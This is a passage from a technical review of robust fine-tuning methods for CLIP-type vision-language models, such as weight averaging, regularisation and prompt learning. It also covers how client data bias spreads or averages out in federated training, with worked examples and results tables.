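- Tan and colleagues saved copies of CLIP during fine-tuning and trained a new last layer on sketches for each copy. Accuracy on sketches still fell as fine-tuning went on, so the features themselves had become worse and not just the classifier.
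- Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, asked CLIP whether an image was a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 26.7% after fine-tuning on object labels, and guessing would give about 25%.
- Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared image features before and after fine-tuning. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry, the two sets scored 0.40.

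Shortcuts in the adaptation data can make the damage much worse. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues trained a small image-text model on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour nearly always revealed the correct label. The model reached 98.5% accuracy on the new task, but its accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%.

### Training the last layer first

Classifiers usually get a new last layer for a new task. If this layer starts with random weights, its early errors are large and have little to do with the quality of the features, but training still changes the encoder to reduce them. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) reduces this problem by freezing the encoder until the last layer works well, and only then training everything together. The errors are then smaller when the encoder starts training, so its features change less.

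With CLIP, the last layer can also start from the vectors of the class texts, which requires no extra training. Mao and colleagues compared the three options for ViT-B/16:

| Last layer at the start of fine-tuning | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 81.0% | 45.1% |
| Class texts | 81.2% | 48.7% |
| Trained first | 81.7% | 54.0% |

The untouched model averaged 53.5% on the variants in this comparison, so training the last layer first removed the whole loss. (These averages are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, because Mao and colleagues report far lower accuracy on ObjectNet for the same untouched model.)

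Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found less encouraging results. LP-FT raised the average on the variants from 53.7% to 55.5%, but the untouched model scored 58.4%. The smaller step size they used for LP-FT may also explain part of the gain. Training the last layer first takes little compute and seems to help, but it is not enough by itself.

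### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT repairs the model after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and compute

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.20 after, $\alpha = 0.4$ gives 0.14. The result is a single model, so it costs no more to run than the original. For a low-rank update, it is enough to multiply the update by $\alpha$, which gives $W + \alpha BA$.

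Tan and colleagues measured the effect for ViT-B/16:

| α | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched) | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.6 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| 0.8 | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 81.5% | 53.8% |

Compared with full fine-tuning, averaging with $\alpha = 0.4$ lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on ImageNet and raises it by 9.7 points on the shifted variants. Its accuracy on the variants is also 5.2 points higher than the untouched model's, so averaging more than recovers what fine-tuning lost. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the averaged model is more accurate than both the untouched and the fully fine-tuned model, on ImageNet and on the variants.

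If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because the one that is right can outweigh the other.

In a deep network, averaging weights differs from averaging outputs. Averaging the weights works here because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, just as the clients' models in federated averaging start from the same weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Why this carries over to shifted data is still an open question.

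Morelli and colleagues found that the features of WiSE-FT's averaged model were closer to the pretrained features (a similarity of 0.83) than a direct average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' features was (0.67).

Newer models seem to benefit as well. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the method to a much larger CLIP-type model after fine-tuning it on one set of bird photographs. Using $\alpha = 0.5$ raised one score on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3 and left it at about 91 on the training task's birds.

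### Choosing the coefficient without data from the new domain

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the new domain, since it was close to the best value in most of their experiments. They warn against choosing training settings by accuracy on the fine-tuning task, because settings that are equally accurate there can differ greatly under shift. In the table above, choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would favour $\alpha = 0.8$ over $\alpha = 0.6$, which gains 0.1 points on ImageNet but loses 3.0 points on the variants.

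A more cautious rule is to take the smallest $\alpha$ whose accuracy on ordinary validation data is within, say, one point of the best. In the table this gives 0.6. If the adaptation data contain several domains, we can also choose $\alpha$ by leaving out one training domain at a time. Trying many values takes little compute because only the fine-tuning runs require training.

The choice of $\alpha$ should not depend on the final test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a report on a fashion search model, tries ten values and selects one on the evaluation benchmarks. It argues that a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That may be true, but in the table above, changing $\alpha$ moves the average on the variants by up to 9.7 points. A score selected this way shows what the best $\alpha$ could achieve, and a team without such data may not find that value.

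Averaging can also fail if the pretrained model is bad at the task. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its test photographs come from new camera locations. On these, Morelli and colleagues report a macro F1 (a score out of 100 that counts every species equally) of 11.0 for the pretrained ViT-B/16 and 35.6 for the fine-tuned one, while WiSE-FT scored 30.8 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 33.1 with $\alpha = 0.8$. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also found no benefit on iWildCam, although averaging helped on DomainNet, where CLIP was already strong. Wortsman and colleagues, by contrast, gained 6.2 points on iWildCam, probably because their main model was a larger CLIP. Since averaging can lower the score, $\alpha = 1$, which uses the fine-tuned model alone, is worth including among the candidates.

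### A different mix for each image

Zhu and colleagues object that no single coefficient is best for everything. In their experiments, ImageNet accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$ and was 3.6 points lower at $\alpha = 0.3$, while accuracy on the variants peaked at 0.3 and was 1.6 points lower at 0.5.

Their alternative, VRF, keeps both models and mixes their predicted probabilities separately for each image:

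1. Before use, collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the untouched model gets wrong, and store their feature vectors.
2. For a new image, measure the distance $d$ from its feature vector to this collection. (They use the distance to the $k$-th nearest vector, not the nearest, so that one wrong label does little harm.)
3. Give the fine-tuned model the weight $\omega = \sigma\left(-(d - a)/b\right)$ and the untouched model the weight $1 - \omega$.

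Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen on ordinary validation data. An image close to the collection resembles cases where fine-tuning helped, so the fine-tuned model gets more weight.

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 84% for an image at distance 0.5 and 46% for one at distance 1.6. On ImageNet and its variants, the nearest images were mostly of particular animal species, while the farthest were tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Suppose the untouched model gives a sketch a 70% probability of being a cow and 30% of being a horse, and the fine-tuned model gives the reverse. With a fixed weight of 60% for the fine-tuned model, the combined prediction would be "horse", at 54%, whereas with VRF's weight of 46% it is "cow", at 52%.

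VRF raised average accuracy on the variants by 1.5 to 2.0 points compared with mixing the two models' outputs with one fixed coefficient, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Its advantage over WiSE-FT on the variants was smaller, at 0.8 to 1.5 points. For ViT-B/16 with ordinary fine-tuning, VRF scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the variants, while WiSE-FT scored 82.5% and 60.6%.

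One could also use a detector to send familiar images to the fine-tuned model and all others to the original model. Zhu and colleagues tried five detectors, and none exceeded 58.4% on the variants. Choosing one model for each image discards the other model's prediction, even when both are informative.

The objection to a single coefficient is correct, but VRF gains only about one point and has to run every image through two models. It also assumes that the model has some ability on the task before fine-tuning. A team that can run only one model loses little by using WiSE-FT.

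### Staying close to the pretrained model during training

We can penalise the model during training for departing from the pretrained one, instead of repairing it afterwards. The simplest penalty is on changes in the weights, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the outputs, and a large change can have a small effect. Tan and colleagues got better results by penalising changes in the outputs. With a suitable penalty, ViT-B/16 reached 82.45% on ImageNet and 62.24% on the five variants.

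The training images may all be ordinary photographs, however, and agreement on those does not guarantee agreement on sketches. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore compare the models on artificially altered images. For a training image $x$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}$, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_1 \left\| f_\theta(\tilde{x}) - f_0(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2 + \lambda_2 \, \text{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right),$$

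averaged over the images. $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $f_0$ is the pretrained model and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's. The $\lambda_2$ term makes the new model give similar answers for both versions of an image, with KL measuring how far apart two probability distributions are. This is function-space regularisation, because it restricts what the model computes and not its weights.

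Both terms improve accuracy on the ImageNet variants. For the smaller ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 45.4%. Adding only the consistency term gave 48.5%, and adding both gave 52.2%, which is above the original model's 49.8%. The altered images are made from photographs, so the method can only approximate unfamiliar data.

A fixed penalty also limits how well the model learns the new task. Some methods therefore compare the model with a moving average of its own recent weights (a "teacher"), but this average catches up with the model and the penalty fades. TRACER averages the weights over the whole training run, counting the beginning and end more heavily, so the pretrained model keeps its influence. With ViT-B/16 it reached 82.76% on ImageNet and 64.07% on the five variants. Training took about 38% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

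The next table compares methods on ViT-B/16, using the four variants that all three papers share (all but ObjectNet).

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four variants | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 68.3% | 59.5% | Morelli and colleagues |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.1% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | Morelli and colleagues |
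| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | Morelli and colleagues |
| Penalty on changes in image features | 82.8% | 64.5% | Morelli and colleagues |
| Function-space regularisation | 83.3% | 63.0% | Yuan and colleagues |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 65.5% | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |

TRACER has the highest average, but the three results for ordinary fine-tuning differ by 5 points, far more than the gaps between the best methods, so some of TRACER's lead could come from training settings. Its main comparison also leaves out WiSE-FT. On the older ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TRACER was only 0.02 points ahead of the next-best method. Morelli and colleagues also tried a more elaborate penalty, based on a sparse autoencoder, which beat the plain penalty on features by 0.1 points.

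Penalties and weight averaging seem to have largely the same effect. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 63.2% under distribution shift with its penalty alone and 63.5% after adding weight averaging. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), which adapts multimodal embedding models to video search, found that a loss for preserving general ability matched averaging without the need to choose $\alpha$. WiSE-FT is a sensible first choice because it works on a model that a team has already fine-tuned. A penalty is worth trying if the team can train the model again.

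### Learned prompts and new classes

Prompt learning leaves both encoders frozen, and if only the text prompt is trainable, the image features do not change. But it may still reduce robustness, because the learned vectors become part of every class text, including texts for classes that were not in the training data.

CoOp, the standard method, uses the same trainable prompt vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_L$ for every class. The training loss depends only on how well the resulting class vectors $w_k$ separate the training classes. If a change to the prompt moves "cow" and "horse" further apart, the loss falls, regardless of the effect on a class absent from training, such as "camel". Suppose a photograph of a camel has a similarity of 0.26 to the camel text and 0.24 to the cow text. If training lowers the camel similarity to 0.23 and leaves the cow similarity unchanged, the model will classify the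 photograph as a cow.

A learned prompt may have thousands of parameters trained on only a few images per class, so it can easily pick up details that matter only for the training classes. A hand-written template such as "A photo of a {label}." avoids this because it was not fitted to particular classes.

CoCoOp, CoOp's successor, makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network $h$ turns the image vector $z$ into a shift that is added to each prompt vector, giving $v_i + h(z)$. The prompt can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar image, whereas CoOp uses one prompt fitted to all the training images. This tends to reduce the loss of accuracy on new classes, but $h$ has also learned only from the training classes, so it may respond badly to very different images. CoCoOp is also slower. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 32 images, it must encode 32,000 texts, while CoOp can encode 1,000 once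 and use them for the whole batch.

Another option is to keep the learned class vectors close to those from a hand-written prompt, $w_k^{0}$, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| w_k - w_k^{0} \right\|^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps behaviour closer to that of the hand-written prompt but allows less adaptation. The penalty needs no images, so a team that expects camels later can include "camel" in the sum now. PromptSRC applies a similar idea to texts, image features and predictions. Tu and colleagues found that PromptSRC preserved both accuracy and calibration.

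Full fine-tuning can also damage performance on unrelated tasks. In Morelli and colleagues' ViT-B/16 comparison models, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average on four other datasets from 86.7% to 83.1%, while WiSE-FT kept it at 86.5%. Whichever method a team uses, it should test old and new class names together, especially when many clients train the prompt.

### When to leave the model untouched

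The decision depends partly on how much unfamiliar data the model will meet. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning gained 13.1 points on ImageNet and lost 4.5 on the variants. If a share $s$ of the images in use resemble ImageNet and the rest resemble the variants, fine-tuning pays off when

$$13.1\,s > 4.5\,(1 - s),$$

that is, when $s$ is above about 26%. With WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.4$, the adapted model has the higher average for any $s$.

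Adaptation is clearly worthwhile if the model performs poorly without it and the adaptation data resemble the data the model will be used on. On iWildCam, fine-tuning more than tripled the score at new camera locations. But data from the wrong domain may not help. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's photographs, accuracy on its quick drawings fell from 15.7% to 12.9%. The best weight average reached only 17.2%, so a team that needs to recognise such drawings should collect some to train on.

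The model is better left unchanged if it already meets the required accuracy, if users will keep adding new classes, if there are no held-back data on which to check for damage, or if the gain is too small to measure. With 500 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points in either direction, so an apparent gain of 2 points is weak evidence of improvement. Improving the class texts takes less effort than adapting the model, so it is better to try that first.

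## How client bias enters training and what averaging does to it

In federated training, each client adapts the shared model to its own data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For example, a hospital may have only one scanner, or a farm may photograph its cows only on grass. The server never receives the images, but these patterns affect the weights it does receive. Averaging the weights can weaken a client's bias or spread it to every client, and sometimes the bias ends up stronger than if all the data had been pooled.

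### From local data to the shared model

A client's class mix can bias its model towards the more common class. Suppose 90% of a client's animals are cows and 10% are horses. Its local loss is lowest when the cow score, relative to the horse score, is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher than in a model trained on equal numbers. CLIP divides similarities by a temperature of about 0.01, so this is the same as adding 0.022 to the cow similarity. The model would then answer "cow" for a photograph of a horse whose similarity to the horse text had been 0.02 higher than to the cow text. Averaging roughly cancels this shift if another client of the same size has the reverse mix, but the shared model keeps the preference if every client has mostly cows.

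When clients differ in image style, a client with only sketches can learn to rely on features that fail on photographs, because its loss doesn't penalise them. Averaging then dilutes what the client has learned. If it is one of ten clients that count equally, and the other nine don't change a given weight, its local change of 1.0 becomes a change of 0.1 in the shared model. The change can build up over many rounds, unless training on the other clients' photographs keeps reversing it.

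A shortcut is more dangerous than a style because a shortcut predicts the label within the client's data. If a farm's cows stand on grass and its horses on sand, using the ground to tell them apart raises local accuracy, so every local training step strengthens the shortcut. Whether it survives averaging depends on how strong it is and how much of the other clients' data contradicts it.

Wording can act as a shortcut too. If a hospital's staff ask "Where is the fracture?" only when there is one, a multimodal language model can infer from the question that there is a fracture. Clients may also use the same word for different things. If "runner" means a carpet in one shop and a shoe in another, their updates pull the word's vector towards different images, and the averaged vector may match neither kind of image well.

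Differences in how clients label data are the hardest bias to reconcile. Suppose one hospital labels lung nodules as suspicious from 5 mm and another from 10 mm. Averaging their models might produce a threshold of about 7.5 mm, which follows neither hospital's rule, and more training would not fix this.

### Client drift

During the local steps of a round, each client's weights move towards the values that are best for its own data, an effect called client drift. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *FedDAT* that drift can make federated training unstable and leave the shared model worse than it could be.

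A model with a single weight $w$ shows why. Let client A's loss be $2w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and client B's loss be $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Client A's loss rises four times as fast with distance from its optimum, so the average loss is lowest at 0.2, much closer to A's optimum than to B's. The table gives the value that federated averaging settles at after many rounds with a step size of 0.1.

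| Local steps per round | Final shared weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.50 |

With one step per round, client A has more influence on the shared weight because its loss is steeper, and the weight reaches 0.2, the best value for the pooled data. With 50 steps, both clients get almost all the way to their own optimum. The server then averages 0 and 1 equally, although moving to the middle raises client A's loss much more than client B's. The average loss at 0.5 is 56% higher than at 0.2.

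Fewer local steps reduce drift but require more communication. If the clients had the same optimum, the number of local steps would not affect the final value.

### A worked example with one shortcut

The following stylised linear model has two equally common classes, cow and horse, and two cues, shape and background. Each cue is +1 if it points to "cow" and −1 if it points to "horse". The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. If the cues are independent for a given class, the best weight for a cue that matches the label with probability $q$ is half the log odds:

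$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Shape matches the label 80% of the time at every client, so its weight is 0.69 at each of them. Background matches the label 95% of the time at client A, which gives a weight of 1.47, and 50% of the time at client B, which gives a weight of 0. All clients have equally many images and train until their weights are optimal. The new client took no part in training, and background matches the label there only 10% of the time.

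| Model | Background weight | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy at the new client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A alone | 1.47 | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Client B alone | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of A and B | 0.74 | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Average of A and two clients like B | 0.49 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One model trained on the pooled data of A and B | 0.48 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the two cues disagree, the model's prediction depends on which has the larger weight. In the average of A and B, the background weight of 0.74 still exceeds the shape weight of 0.69, so the shared model predicts from the background and scores only 10% at the new client. Averaging also lowers client B's accuracy from 80% to 50%, although B had no shortcut of its own. Adding a second client like B reduces the average background weight to 0.49, which is below the shape weight, so the shared model predicts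 from shape instead.

Pooling A's and B's data would also have prevented the failure. Background matches the label in 72.5% of the pooled images, which gives a weight of only 0.48. Averaging the clients' weights gives 0.74 because the log odds rise steeply as the match rate nears 100%, so a client with an almost perfect shortcut returns a very large weight. The averaged model follows the background once client A holds more than 47% of the data, whereas a pooled model does only above 67%.

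Opposite biases can cancel when client models are averaged. If the background matches the label 95% of the time at one client and 5% at the other, their weights on the background are 1.47 and −1.47, which average to 0. The shared model scores 80% everywhere, though each client would have reached 95% on its own data by using its shortcut.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

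- **Many rounds.** If clients train to completion in every round, the average of A and B stays at 0.74. With a single small step per round it would approach the pooled value of 0.48. Real training usually lies between these extremes, so the number of local steps could decide which cue wins.
- **Non-linear models.** In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so averaging the weights doesn't average the behaviour. A network also has many graded cues, and its accuracy would probably decline gradually instead of jumping from 80% to 10%.
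- **A frozen encoder.** The pretrained model has shortcuts of its own. If its features mix shape and background, a client that trains only a prompt may be unable to use one without the other.

### Bias that spreads and bias that averages out

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, observed both outcomes with real data. They trained small networks on 1,000 census records from each of 51 clients (the US states and Puerto Rico). For each client, they measured the gap in how the model treated people with the same true label in different groups, such as men and women. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 is the maximum.

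In income prediction, the average gap between the sexes was 0.146 for models that clients trained alone, 0.177 for a model trained on pooled data and 0.198 for the federated model. Clients with a large gap of their own tended to benefit from joining, while those with a small gap, like client B above, tended to lose. On two other tasks, about health insurance and employment, federated training reduced the gaps about as much as pooling did. Chang and Shokri's results clearly show that federated training can add bias, but they don't support the paper's general warning that it does.

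On the income task, the bias spread through the 104 of the network's 1,792 weights that applied to sex, one of the inputs. The most biased client's local training increased these weights, and averaging passed part of the increase on. Multiplying the 104 weights by 0.1 after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. This repair would be much harder in a vision-language model, where no small set of weights is known in advance to represent sex or background.

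*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Training* (2024) warns that a model may look fair over all patients and still be biased at individual hospitals. This can happen when opposite biases cancel in the overall measurement. Suppose a model misses a disease in 30% of women and 10% of men at one hospital, and the reverse at another. If each sex's cases are split equally between the hospitals, the overall miss rate is 20% for both women and men.

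The most direct evidence on backgrounds comes from an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-18. In their 2025 conference paper *Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained it on photographs of animals and vehicles, with seven backgrounds per class, and tested it on other backgrounds. With seven clients and federated averaging, the shared model scored 8 to 15 points higher than the average of the clients' local models. Averaging helped, perhaps because the clients had different shortcuts, though the shared model had also learned from more images.

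The shared model still relied on backgrounds. In six example images with the animals masked, it predicted an animal with a probability of 46% to 95%. For instance, it associated grass with dogs and rivers with cows.

### Breaking the link between object and background

Qi and colleagues' method, FedDDL, changes the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label. Their starting point is that an ordinary classifier learns

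$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_B P(Y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label and $B$ the background. The factor $P(B \mid X)$ is the problem, because grass is more common in images of dogs. Deconfounding replaces it with $P(B)$, the overall frequency of each background, as if someone had assigned backgrounds at random.

Each client approximates this on its own computer. A pretrained detector finds the object from its class name and draws a box around it. The client then blends random groups of backgrounds and pastes objects from other images onto them, keeping each object's label. It trains on both the original and the recombined images.

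In the worked example, random backgrounds would match the label 50% of the time. If client A trained on equal numbers of original and recombined images, the share of its images whose background matches the label would fall from 95% to 72.5%, and its background weight would fall from 1.47 to 0.48. Client A's model would then follow shape even before averaging.

FedDDL also reduces differences between clients. Each client uses the shared model to extract features from images of the objects alone and averages them into one vector per class. The server averages these vectors across clients, and local training pulls each image's features towards the vector of its class and away from the vectors of other classes.

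On one of the two animal tests, federated averaging scored 52.8% on unseen backgrounds. Recombined images raised this to 57.8%, and the full method reached 62.5%. Across all four tests, the full method gained 7 to 10 points. With recombined images, the highest class probability for each of the six masked examples fell to between 15% and 29%. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give 10%.

This approach requires that the detector can find the object and that the bias lies outside the object's bounding box. It may work well for a photo of a dog on grass, but a client cannot remove the pencil strokes from a sketch of a dog because they form the dog itself.

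### Separating class from style

In *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study client bias caused by image style. They used an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-10, and gave each client images from one domain. In their example, a local model learns to recognise a "sketch giraffe" instead of a giraffe.

Researchers found that the features in ordinary federated training varied in only a few directions. In the covariance matrix of the features, many singular values, which measure the variation in each direction, were close to zero. A client needs only a few directions to separate classes drawn in one style, but separating them in other styles may require different ones.

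Their method, F2DC, splits a feature map $f$ with a learned mask $M$, whose values lie close to 0 or 1:

$$f^+ = M \odot f, \qquad f^- = (1 - M) \odot f$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication. Training makes $f^+$ predict the correct class and $f^-$ the most likely wrong one, so that $f^-$ collects features tied to the client's style. Deleting $f^-$ would lose useful information. In a sketch of an animal, for example, the strokes are part of the style but also form the animal's outline. A second small network therefore adjusts $f^-$ until it supports the correct class, and the model adds the result back to $f^+$.

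On the four styles in PACS, average accuracy rose from 66.4% with federated averaging to 76.5%. The gains were 16 points on art paintings, 14 on photographs, and about 5 each on cartoons and sketches. Splitting and correcting the features accounted for 8.9 points of the 10.1-point average gain.

The remaining gain of about 1.1 points came from new averaging weights, which depend on a client's share of the data and its distance from an even division among domains. In practice, the formula makes the weights nearly equal. With the settings for PACS, a client with 20% of the data gets only about 9% more weight than one with 10%, whereas federated averaging would give it twice the weight. This limits the influence of a large client, but a style held by many clients can still dominate.

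Training included all four styles, so these results concern fairness between known styles and do not show how F2DC handles a new one. FedDDL's test on unseen backgrounds is stronger evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. Neither study used a pretrained vision-language model as its classifier, although FedDDL used one as its object detector. Such a model may already separate objects from styles much better than a small classifier does.

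### Client bias in prompts for CLIP

In *FedMPT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a contrastive model, with both encoders frozen. Their task, naming every object in an image, creates another kind of shortcut. If cats often sit on chairs in a client's images, a learned prompt may raise the score for "chair" whenever an image contains a cat.

One causal model divides image content into generic factors, which hold for all clients, and client-specific factors. Both affect the image, but only the generic factors should determine the labels. A cat's shape is generic, while its frequent appearance with a chair may be specific to one client. When a client has few images, local training cannot separate the two kinds of factor, and the model learns a mixture.

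FedMPT tries to separate them through conditions under which objects really appear together. A language model generates general conditions, such as background, spatial layout and object pose. Each condition gets its own trainable prompt, which the method matches to regions of the image. A small network then weights each condition. For example, an indoor scene could support "chair" next to "cat", while a street scene would not. The server averages the prompts and the small added networks.

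The team grouped images by their CLIP features and gave each client one group, changing the number of groups to vary how much clients differed. With more groups, mean average precision on the VOC2007 photographs fell from 87.7 to 82.0 for one established prompt method and from 84.2 to 76.1 for another. (Mean average precision is higher when images that contain an object are ranked above those that don't.) FedMPT's lead over the next-best method grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

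More groups also meant more clients with fewer images each, so the small local datasets could explain some of the decline. The causal interpretation is less certain than the scores because it requires that the conditions carry the whole effect of the image on the labels and that client-specific factors don't affect them. Nothing guarantees this when a language model proposes the conditions. Still, the results are good evidence that client bias enters the prompts even when both encoders are frozen.

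CLIP can also bring its own bias, as its shortcuts before adaptation suggest. In *Fair Federated Learning with Biased Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue that uneven client data may amplify CLIP's unequal treatment of groups. Their method, FF-DVP, adds a fairness objective to trainable visual prompts and uses classification layers that learn client-specific knowledge and fairness constraints. They report fairer results and better convergence in recognising facial attributes. A federation can therefore address bias from CLIP and from client data in the same training run, but fairness between groups of faces is a narrower aim than accuracy on unfamiliar images.

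### Differences in images and differences in questions

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of difference between clients in visual question answering. Their vision-language models combine image and text features and, in most cases, choose from a fixed list of answers. Each client had a different type of question in one benchmark, a different kind of scene in another, and a whole dataset of its own in a third.

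In their method, FedDAT, each client adds three adapters to its frozen model:

1. The shared adapter, which the client trains and sends to the server.
2. A frozen copy of the shared adapter from the start of the round, which preserves what other clients contributed.
3. A local adapter, which learns from the client's own data and never leaves the client.

The frozen copy and the local adapter together act as a teacher. The shared adapter learns from the correct answers and the teacher's predictions, and the teacher learns from the shared adapter's predictions. Only the shared adapter is used after training, so FedDAT sends no more data and takes no more computation to run than ordinary averaging of adapters. The table gives average accuracy on the clients' own test data for the models ViLT and VAuLT.

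| What differs between clients | Model | Separate adapters | Averaged adapters | FedDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | ViLT | 39.7% | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| Question type | VAuLT | 37.2% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Scene | ViLT | 31.9% | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Scene | VAuLT | 28.6% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| Whole dataset | ViLT | 54.7% | 57.1% | 61.1% |
| Whole dataset | VAuLT | 53.1% | 51.7% | 55.9% |

Ordinary averaging raised scores by 4 to 9 points when the clients differed in question type, but by less than a point, if at all, when they differed in scene. The benchmarks also contain different questions, so the comparison is not exact. FedDAT improved on ordinary averaging in every row, which suggests that averaging had lost useful knowledge from individual clients or from the federation.

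### When uneven data do little harm

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedVLMBench*, found that uneven data need not reduce accuracy much. They fine-tuned two multimodal language models, one based on LLaVA's design with CLIP's image encoder and one with no separate image encoder. In a multi-task test on everyday images, each of four clients had a different task. With federated averaging, the LLaVA-type model reached 91.1% in classification and 75.6% in question answering, compared with 91.3% and 75.5% with pooled data. A medical version with three tasks gave similar results.

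These results are mostly close to centralised performance for both visual and text-based tasks, although the LLaVA-type model's score for locating objects fell from 0.405 to 0.357.

Results were worse when all clients had the same task but different parts of the data. The next table gives the LLaVA-type model's results with federated averaging.

| Task | Pooled data | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|
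| Medical questions, accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Science captions, CIDEr score | 7.55 | 7.50 | 7.48 |
| Aircraft classification, accuracy | 76.4% | 72.1% | 60.3% |
| Organ detection, overlap with the true region | 0.584 | 0.565 | 0.484 |

The uneven split hardly affected question answering and captioning, but it lowered the aircraft classification score by 11.8 points. The model without an image encoder dropped further on that task, from 72.1% to 49.3%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA-type model's trainable connector helps with uneven data. That is possible, but the two models also differ in their language models and pretraining.

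The two findings are compatible because uneven data do not always create conflict between clients. In the multi-task test, one client answered questions while another located objects, and the instruction told the model which task to do. No client could lower its loss by changing how the model performed another client's task. In aircraft classification, each client had images of planes from only a few manufacturers. It could lower its loss by making the model favour those manufacturers for every image, which directly harmed the other clients.

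Ordinary averaging may therefore be enough when clients would give the same answer to the same image and question, particularly for text-based tasks. Zheng and colleagues are less convincing when they call existing optimisation methods ineffective for uneven visual data. With the LLaVA-type model, one such method, FedYogi, scored 0.536 in organ detection on the uneven split, compared with 0.484 for federated averaging, although it did worse in aircraft classification. None of these tests included a domain that was new to all clients.

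### Signs of client bias without sharing data

The server can compare the directions in which clients change the model. If $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s new weights minus the weights it received, the agreement between clients $i$ and $j$ is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}.$$

In the worked example, both clients first train from zero weights. Client A's update to the shape and background weights is (0.69, 1.47) and client B's is (0.69, 0), which gives a similarity of 0.43. In the second round, both start from the average, (0.69, 0.74). Client A then adds 0.74 to the background weight and client B subtracts 0.74, so the similarity is −1. Disagreement can therefore be easier to see later in training, once clients have learned what they have in common. Large local updates that average to nearly zero are another sign of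 disagreement.

Client updates can disagree because of differences in class mix, style or labelling, or by chance when clients have few images, so disagreement alone doesn't identify the cause. As a baseline, each client can train on two random halves of its data and report the similarity between the two updates. If the similarity is 0.8 between halves but only 0.1 between two clients, chance is an unlikely explanation.

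FedIIR aligns gradients across clients, which forces updates to agree rather than detecting disagreement. When Qi and colleagues tested it, its accuracy ranged from 2.9 points below federated averaging to 2.0 points above it.

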